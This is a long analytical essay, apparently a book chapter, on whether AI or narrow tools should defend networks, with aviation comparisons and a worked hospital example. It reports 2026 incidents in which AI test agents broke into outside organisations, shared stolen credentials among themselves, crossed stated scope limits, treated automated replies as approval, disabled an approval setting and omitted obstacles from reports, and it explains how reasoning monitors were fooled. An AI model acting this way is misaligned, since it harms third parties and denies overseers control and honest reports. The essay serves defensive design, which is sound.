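| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet | Staff had restarted the tests after fixing the known flaws | People decided |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | AI connected the warning signs but did not alert on-call staff, who later removed the intruder | Machine detected, people contained |
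| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach | People |
| 19 July | Spread through OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Machine detected, people contained |
| 20 July | | The two companies worked out that OpenAI's agents were responsible | People |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model | People |

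Software detected the problem each time, and the worst delays came afterwards. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert and correctly linked it to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Faster approval would not have helped, because the staff had plenty of time and made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Software allowed to stop any test that triggered such an alert might have prevented the breach by interrupting an experiment. But a company whose tools raise many harmless alerts could not reasonably interrupt its work for every one.

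At Hugging Face, the software left people out of the decision by mistake. Anzenna, a security company that analysed Hugging Face's technical timeline, explains that the AI combined several ambiguous signals into a clear sign of an attack but didn't raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call received it. Hugging Face hasn't published the time of this alert, so the length of the resulting delay is not publicly known.

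The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on a Saturday morning. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that the agents had about two days. As with the Swiss Air Force in 2014, the people it needed were not there. The company has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

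The clearest case of people being too slow is 19 July, when OpenAI's staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the tests after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, the agents solved one of their assigned test problems.

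#### Who was attacking

People needed much longer to identify the attacker than to stop it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, a week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted it again about stolen credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

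This delay is a strong argument against automatic retaliation. The agents attacked through a third party's hijacked computing account, so a system that struck back at the apparent source would have hit a bystander. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) adds that the breach would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A week of uncertainty would then have been much more dangerous, and a hasty response could have made the crisis worse. In the actual case, two companies that had reason to trust each other settled the matter by talking.

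AI was more useful in the investigation. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. This is a mild form of the dependence on a few developers discussed earlier, in which a supplier's rules block defensive work when it is needed.

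The company also didn't know which model was behind the attack, so it couldn't have deliberately picked an unrelated one to reduce the risk of both models failing in the same way. There is no evidence that GLM-5.2 shared the attacking model's faults.

#### How the agents worked together

The incident is also relevant to collusion. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks and had not been told to cooperate, but they used the internal software service as a message board to share passwords, techniques and stolen files. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that rewarded models for working together with an approved tool. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

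Difficulty made this behaviour more likely, because agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for another way. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

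This weakens the hope that AI systems won't cooperate against their users unless someone sets them up to do so, although these agents were all on the same side and no attacker had won over a defender's AI. In a defence made of many copies of one model, the copies would have similar opportunities to cooperate against their users.

#### Whether speed was the decisive advantage

The agents were more persistent than quick. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour, a rate that a team of human intruders could keep up. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a single server to controlling several groups of servers, which is no faster than many criminals. They did have bursts of speed, and once gained control of two groups of servers within a second.

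The agents mostly used familiar weaknesses. Anzenna argues that a competent human tester would have recognised each of them, and that the difficulty was the volume of attempts, since thousands of failures hid the few that worked. Each failed attempt barely set the agents back but gave the defenders more to examine. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

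This fits Hutchins's view that companies should fix basic weaknesses and respond to alerts faster, but it fits less well with his advice to treat AI attackers as a distraction. Closing one route doesn't stop an attacker that can try hundreds more with little effort. One of Hugging Face's protections blocked the agents' first approach as intended, and they found two other ways through the same system.

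A hostile attacker could have done much more harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Anzenna, it ran every potentially destructive cloud command in a test mode that changed nothing. The defenders lost some secrets and private data because of their two-day delay at the weekend, but they might have lost the company if the intruder had wanted to wipe the servers.

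### Which decisions defenders have delegated

Companies have largely handed detection and the first sorting of alerts to software. Hutchins notes that security teams were already using machine learning for this more than a decade ago. Some companies, including PayPal, also let software block or isolate things by itself when it is very likely to be right. These are reflex decisions, and people can usually reverse them within minutes.

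The Hugging Face alert is a real example of the problem raised earlier, that people can respond only to the alerts software passes on. Even a company that requires human approval for every defensive action has delegated the filtering of alerts to software.

People at both Hugging Face and OpenAI made the campaign decisions. They chose when to take services offline, which servers to rebuild and when to stop the tests, often with AI's help. They also kept the policy decisions, such as whether to tell the public, whether to involve the police and whether to go on training the model.

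OpenAI is now partly automating one of these campaign decisions. Its monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the choice staff made on 27 June. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although an earlier alert would have achieved little under the old rule.

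The new procedure can still take an hour. That would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took days, but criminals in CrowdStrike's figures break out in half an hour on average. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to stop tests automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond. Staff would still make the decision if they responded in time.

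## Narrow tools that act faster than people

An automatic stop of the kind OpenAI is working on can be a very simple program that checks whether anyone has answered an alert and ends the test if nobody has. It has no aims of its own, so it can't pursue aims its owners didn't intend. This suggests that defenders could escape the dilemma by matching an attacker's speed with narrow tools, each built for one task and simple enough for people to test its behaviour or prove it correct.

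### What makes a narrow tool trustworthy

The fuse in an electric plug, for example, has only one task, which is to cut the current when too much flows. Its specification states how much is too much and how quickly the fuse must react, and the manufacturer can test fuses from every batch. A fuse has no goals of its own that could conflict with its user's. It can still fail, for instance if someone fits one with too high a rating, but electricians know these failures and can look for them.

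Software can have the same qualities if its task is small. A mathematical proof covers every case the specification describes. Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, but they can still justify a good deal of confidence. If a tool fails each test with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the tool fails less than once in 100 uses, provided that real use resembles the tests.

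### Taking the controls from a pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or no longer know which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) exists to prevent them.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout "recover" over the radio. The student's F-16 then rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself.

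The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to turn away. If the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is safe.

The hardest part was deciding when the system should take over. An early takeover would interfere with low flying, and pilots who found the system a nuisance could switch it off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers found the right moment by having pilots fly towards terrain, pull out at their own limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. This gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between when a takeover stops being annoying and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. According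 to Aviation Today (2018), tests put the last moment at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds. Removing the pilot's approval has very little downside here, because the software acts only when an alert pilot would already have acted.

The designers required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then to stay out of the way of the mission, and last to prevent collisions. When these requirements conflict, it should do nothing, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without it. In development tests, it made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. By the formula above, that suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 560 under similar conditions.

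Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026). The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) puts the total at 15 people. Both totals already exceed the Air Force's forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service. They differ partly because investigators disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited software with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

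Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme and revived it only after a 2003 review showed how many deaths it could prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy now plans to install it too. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much might fly more aggressively, which would offset some of the safety it adds.

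### When a person and a machine give opposite orders

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the crew about nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, orders a climb or descent. The devices on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots carry out the orders, but the tool works only if both crews obey.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. A controller in Zurich, who was handling both aircraft, noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on each aircraft, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The transcript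 in the report's appendix records one of the Tupolev's crew saying, "It says 'climb'", and another replying that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and reported this to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, which happened 36 seconds after TCAS had told them to descend.

The TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but the people responsible for aviation had not agreed clearly enough in advance whether crews should obey TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that crews had only one procedure after a TCAS order, "to follow" it, but the BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a warning 17 months earlier, when a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS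 and two aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided over Japan. Letting a person overrule a fast tool can be dangerous if that person has older or poorer information.

A tool can also fail to prevent an accident because its designers limited what it does. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Wagner's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that TCAS, the airliner's collision-avoidance system, warned the crew about 20 seconds beforehand but gave no order to climb or descend. The system "worked as designed": it gives no such orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because its designers wanted to avoid nuisance alerts. In simulations of its successor, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 per cent. People had known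 about the limit for years, but aircraft still flew where TCAS offered little protection. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames failures in airspace design and oversight by the aviation authority and the army.

### The Patriot shootings

Air defence is harder, because the tool must identify an object before deciding whether to destroy it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, after the system reported a ballistic missile, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode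 and fired.

One of the accidents happened even though a person had approved the shot, and the lack of such approval contributed to the other. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal was also probably not working, and the Patriot crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Automation bias is a danger even with a narrow tool, especially if its operators have a minute or less to question it.

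The number of friendly flights also made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would have created about two false targets. A tool that is almost always right can still destroy friendly aircraft if nearly everything it detects is friendly.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than Patriot because mountains don't move. An unnecessary climb also does little harm, while a mistaken Patriot launch is irreversible. Narrowness alone is therefore a poor reason to let a tool act without approval. The tool also needs reliable information, and its errors need to be tolerable.

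### Quarantine and isolated passwords

Some actions in computer security are more like Auto GCAS than Patriot. Hutchins, who doubts that AI explains attackers' speed, describes several in his MalwareTech essay, none of which needs generative AI. When a technician logs into an employee's Windows computer remotely, the computer may keep a hash, a scrambled form of the technician's password, in memory. An intruder who copies this hash can often use it to log into other machines without learning the password.

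Security software can recognise many attempts to copy these hashes, and ordinary work rarely triggers false alerts. When an alert appears, Hutchins recommends immediately cutting the computer off from the company network and the internet, and locking any accounts whose passwords may have leaked. Staff can undo both steps if the alert was false, but Hutchins warns that they can't undo a ransomware attack.

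A better defence is to prevent the intruder from copying credentials. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, stores them in a protected area outside the normal operating system. Another Windows tool, LAPS, gives each computer a different local administrator password, so an intruder who steals one can't use it on every machine. Firewalls can block unnecessary connections between computers. In the timing condition, these barriers lengthen the attacker's time to lasting harm without requiring anyone to make a decision during the attack.

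Much of the work of making an automatic response safe happens outside the tool. For example, automatic quarantine is riskier for a hospital server than for a laptop, because disconnecting the server could interrupt treatment. The hospital can exempt the server, but that gives an intruder a good reason to target it. It could instead keep a second server ready, so that the tool can disconnect the first without stopping the service.

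### Proposals for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more capable systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, which people tend to treat as one property. An autopilot can be autonomous without being general, and a chess program can be far better than people at one game. Aguirre worries most about a system that combines all three at or above the level of the best humans, because he thinks people could neither predict nor control it.

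Aguirre instead proposes "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would lack at least one of those three properties. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while safer designs would get some protection from liability. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But governments would have to agree on the caps before anyone built the systems he fears, so his proposal relies on human coordination that a fast attacker might not leave time for.

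David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, offer a more technical approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may only limit the probability of harm, not rule it out.

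For example, an AI might propose new firewall rules for a hospital. The world model would describe which computers can send data to which others under any set of rules. The specification might require that heart monitors can always reach the nurses' station and that no outside computer can reach patient records. If the verifier accepts a proof that the proposed rules meet both requirements, the hospital can use them without trusting the AI. The hospital can also check a set of emergency rules beforehand, so that software can switch to them within a second during an attack.

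Proof becomes much harder once people or physical processes matter. Engineers can describe a firewall exactly, but nobody has an exact model of how patients, staff and criminals will behave. A proof based on a poor model would be mathematically correct but might give very little protection.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause serious harm. Software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set.

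A Scientist AI could check actions faster than a person and consider dangers that no fixed rule covers. But it would not be a narrow tool, because predicting harm in many situations would require broad knowledge of people, politics and technology. Trust in it would depend on whether its training had left it without aims, which is much harder to check than how a fuse behaves.

Work on both ideas has progressed. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding research along the lines Dalrymple proposed, with a budget of £59 million. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI. The clearest measured progress is in writing proofs about software. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded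 on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language made for verification, and on 27 per cent in Lean, a language mathematicians also use for proofs. On an older Dafny test, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

Proofs about AI systems themselves lag far behind. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of experimental neural networks for a drone version of the airborne collision-avoidance system. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, while a modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers. For now, having a large AI write a small program that people can verify is more realistic than verifying the AI itself.

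### An attacker who goes around the tool

Auto GCAS earned its strong record by preventing collisions with the ground, but a computer defence faces intruders who look for its weaknesses. If Credential Guard protects the stored passwords, an intruder can record the keys that an employee types. An intruder who knows what triggers quarantine can also trigger it on purpose, using the company's own defence to shut down its computers. Past tests are therefore a much weaker guide to future failures, because the attacker will choose the cases that the tests left out.

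The earlier model of delegation can show how much this matters. Let *u* be the chance that an attack falls outside the tool's task. Suppose the tool leaves a 10 per cent risk of losing when it works, and people otherwise defend themselves at human speed and lose half the time. The total risk is

0.5*u* + 0.1(1 − *u*) = 0.1 + 0.4*u*.

An AI defender with a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned gave a total risk of 28 per cent. The tool is safer if *u* is below 45 per cent. If the attacker is a rogue AI whose training resembles the defender's, the AI defender's total risk rises to 64 per cent. The tool's risk never exceeds 50 per cent, so in that case it is safer for any value of *u*.

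But if attackers become so fast that people defending themselves lose 90 per cent of the time, the tool beats the AI defender on an ordinary day only if *u* is below 22.5 per cent. A clever attacker might easily push *u* above that. Defenders can combine tools that cover different routes and use general AI between attacks to look for gaps, but they would still be exposed to a new kind of attack until someone updated the tools.

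### Competition from agents

Defenders may also abandon tools because agents are more useful. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts will outcompete one that only advises people, partly because it doesn't wait for approval. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, run their own experiments, and decide how long to think about a problem.

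The argument about delay is strong against an AI adviser, but it doesn't apply to a narrow tool that acts by itself. Auto GCAS acts without anyone's approval, and a general agent would add little in the last second and a half before a crash. Buyers may also prefer a cheap tool they can predict. In a 2003 review, the Air Force estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

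Branwen's point about learning is harder to answer. During a long intrusion, an agent can investigate an unfamiliar computer, form a theory about what the attacker wants and test it, which a quarantine rule can't do. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, and no narrow tool could have done this. Competition is therefore much more likely to displace narrow tools in decisions made over a long campaign than in split-second responses. Aguirre proposes changing the incentives through caps and liability, which would have to bind rivals as well.

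### Tools written by general AI

Even a company that uses only narrow tools may depend on general AI, because programmers increasingly use AI to write software. A misaligned AI could leave a hidden weakness in a quarantine program and exploit it years later. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture. He showed how a compiler (a program that turns readable code into code a computer can run) could secretly add a back door to other programs, which no one would find by reading those programs' source code.

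A proof can let people check software without trusting whoever wrote it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute, no matter who solved it. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software with "proof-carrying code", in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine line by line, and they only need to do this once. Even if a misaligned AI wrote both the program and the proof, the checker would reject any program that broke the rules.

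The checker can't test whether the rules were the right ones. The hospital requires that no outside computer reach patient records, and an AI could meet that requirement by locking doctors out too. It could also leak the records through a route the specification doesn't mention. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4 matched its specification. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the processor worked perfectly, and in 2018 other researchers showed that many processors leaked secrets through tiny differences in timing.

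If a general AI also writes the specification and the world model, people must again trust the AI unless they understand the specification well enough to notice what is missing. They can do this for a rule about which computers may connect, but "keep the hospital safe" has no short mathematical translation. For specifications between these two, the hospital could use competing critics, as in Drexler's design, to look in advance for harmful programs that meet the specification.

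## Bounds that people set in advance

A rule about which computers may connect to which is simple enough for people to understand and for software to enforce. Rules like this could also constrain a capable AI. The AI could investigate an unfamiliar attack, which a narrow tool can't do, but people would have decided beforehand how much it may do in response. A delegated system's bounds are these limits on what it may do, where, how fast and for how long. People can debate the bounds for months before an attack, and the AI can still respond within seconds when one starts.

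### Kinds of bounds

A company that gives a new employee a payment card can limit it in five ways.

- **Kind of action.** The card pays for travel but not for cash withdrawals.
- **Reversibility.** It buys only refundable tickets.
- **Area.** It works in one country.
- **Duration.** It expires at the end of the month.
- **Rate.** It allows £200 a day.

The rate limit matters most when nobody is watching. If the accounts department checks the card once a week, a dishonest employee can spend at most £1,400 before anyone notices. Similarly, the most harm a defence system can do before people step in is the harm per action, times the number of actions it is allowed per minute, times the minutes people need to notice and stop it.

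Reversibility is harder to judge because it depends on the circumstances. Staff can reconnect a computer in a minute, but if it was controlling a patient's drug dose, they may not be able to undo any harm to the patient while it was disconnected.

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece on security at machine speed, recommends narrow permissions and quick ways to reverse an action. It says people should set boundaries and check results instead of making every decision. It warns that a company can't safely automate decisions about machines it doesn't know it has. Its advice to widen the permissions as the system earns confidence is riskier, because a misaligned AI could behave well in order to earn that confidence.

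### One defended network

Suppose a hospital with 2,000 office computers lets an AI defend its network. After some weeks of discussion between doctors, managers and security staff, it settles on these rules. (The figures are invented.)

| The AI's authority | Actions |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Disconnect an office computer or lock a staff account for up to two hours; block an outside address; switch to emergency firewall rules that staff have already checked |
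| Needs a person's approval | Disconnect a server or a whole ward; keep anything disconnected for longer; exceed the rate limit; restore a server from backup |
| Forbidden | Touch bedside equipment; delete backups or logs; lock out security staff; change its own permissions; act on any computer outside the hospital |

The AI also cannot disconnect more than 20 computers in any ten minutes. If it starts disconnecting healthy computers and the person on call needs 15 minutes to stop it, it can disconnect at most 40 of the 2,000.

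The rate limit has a price. Suppose an intruder's program doubles the number of infected computers every five minutes, so that it quadruples in ten. The AI disconnects 20 at once and 20 more every ten minutes. If *n* computers are infected when it starts, it gains ground only if

4(*n* − 20) < *n*,

which means that *n* must be below 27. With 26 infected computers, 6 remain after the first round and grow to 24. The second round leaves 4, which grow to 16, and the third removes them all. With 27, the infection outgrows the defence unless a person lifts the limit. A hospital that wants a strict rate limit therefore needs early detection too.

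The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. If the AI has to keep waiting, an intruder who attacks at three in the morning may destroy a server before anyone responds. But if the AI can go ahead without an answer, it has authority to act alone whenever staff are busy. The hospital could set a different rule for each action. For example, it could let the AI disconnect the payroll server after ten minutes without an answer, but always require approval to disconnect a ward.

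The ban on touching bedside equipment gives an intruder a reason to hide there, so the hospital needs to protect that equipment with separate barriers and keep spare devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tells organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

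None of these rules should depend on the AI choosing to follow them. The hospital can give the AI an account that cannot delete backups, and route its commands through a small separate program that counts disconnections and blocks any after the twentieth. People can test or verify that program as they would any narrow tool.

### What bounds are worth

The earlier decision model counted a misaligned defender as a certain loss. Bounds change that, because a misaligned AI can do less damage. They also make a loyal AI less effective, as the rate limit did. Let *B* be the chance of losing with a misaligned defender inside bounds, and *L* the chance with a loyal one. The total risk is then

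*mB* + (1 − *m*)*L*.

In one example, the attacker is a rogue AI that resembles the defender, so the chance that the defender is misaligned, *m*, is 0.6. If bounds reduce the chance of losing to 0.3 with a misaligned defender and raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 with a loyal one, the total risk of losing is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. The risk is 0.5 with human-speed defence and 0.64 with delegation without bounds.

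But bounds can fail. If they fail with probability *f*, and a misaligned AI then causes a certain loss, the total risk becomes

0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7*f*) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.42*f*.

If the bounds fail half the time, the risk is 0.47, only slightly lower than when people defend at human speed. Once the failure rate *f* exceeds about 0.57, people do better on their own.

With these figures, bounds that always hold reduce the total risk only if *m* is above 12.5 per cent. Below that, they add more risk by hindering a defender that is probably loyal than they remove by restraining one that isn't. Many people would still want them at a lower *m*, because losing control to a defence system may be permanent. The bounded AI does better than the narrow tool modelled earlier if more than 40 per cent of attacks fall outside the tool's task.

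The result depends heavily on *f*, which must describe how often bounds fail against a system trying to get past them. A hospital could run a loyal AI for years without learning much about *f*, since a loyal AI has no reason to look for gaps in its bounds. The security tests of 2026 are more informative because some AI agents went beyond what their testers intended. But in some of these cases the agents crossed a limit, while in others people had set the limit wrongly or not at all.

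### Limits that people set wrongly

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner had left them connected. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information they had to find. Anthropic concluded at the time that the cause was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

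In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January, Anthropic judged the models more harshly. It found that they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It did this much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearly stated limit might have prevented that breach.

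AISI had a similar problem the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days. In the most serious case, a person outside AISI noticed something wrong and refused the agent's request.

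AISI tightened its controls afterwards, but in a later test a configuration error let the models start with more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The models had no internet access this time, so the error did no harm outside the test. Anthropic and AISI have more experience of testing AI agents than almost anyone, so a hospital writing its first set of bounds will probably leave more gaps than they did.

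### Limits that models crossed

In other cases, the people who set the limits are harder to blame. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 less. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked something else. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for instance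 because it considered the action harmless.

AISI had again switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour in its public products. The model may also have acted differently because of signs that it was in a simulation. The 29.2 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack a real target, but the test does show that the model can fail to follow an instruction about scope.

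Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the hospital, "needs a person's approval" should therefore mean that the software blocks the command until an identified staff member confirms it.

OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its actions to users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests why this is hard to fix. OpenAI had been training its models not to give up on tasks too early, and the new model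 was better at this. But an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through those that people set on purpose. Defenders may face the same trade-off, because they want an AI that is hunting an intruder to be persistent.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. A supervisor who relies on an AI's own reports might not learn that it had reached one of its bounds.

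Good results are hard to interpret too. Socket, which sells software security, describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags, about one in 1,600 tasks. The earlier Sol model raised 73. But in one of the flagged cases, Astra switched off the setting that required approval for each action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

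### Whether the bounds would hold

In the illustration, bounds stopped being worthwhile at a failure rate of 57 per cent. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. If the hospital's only bounds were written instructions, and they failed at these rates, they would be worthwhile for the newer models but not for Mythos 5. But these models were trying to finish an assigned task. A defender whose goal was to betray the hospital would ignore its instructions whenever that helped, so the failure rate *f* would be close to 1.

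Bounds that other software enforces look better. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. The filters on one of its public models would have stopped all three breaches it disclosed in July. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. The hospital's small program would not have this weakness because it counts disconnections and doesn't read the AI's explanations for them.

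Barriers between parts of a network are less reassuring. OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment before the Hugging Face breach. In AISI's later test, the one with the configuration error, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network with strong security controls in all 23 completed runs, although AISI had left no deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre points out that this result doesn't show whether the models could evade a capable security team. But the result does suggest that a hospital should not rely on its firewall alone to keep a leading AI model inside its permitted area.

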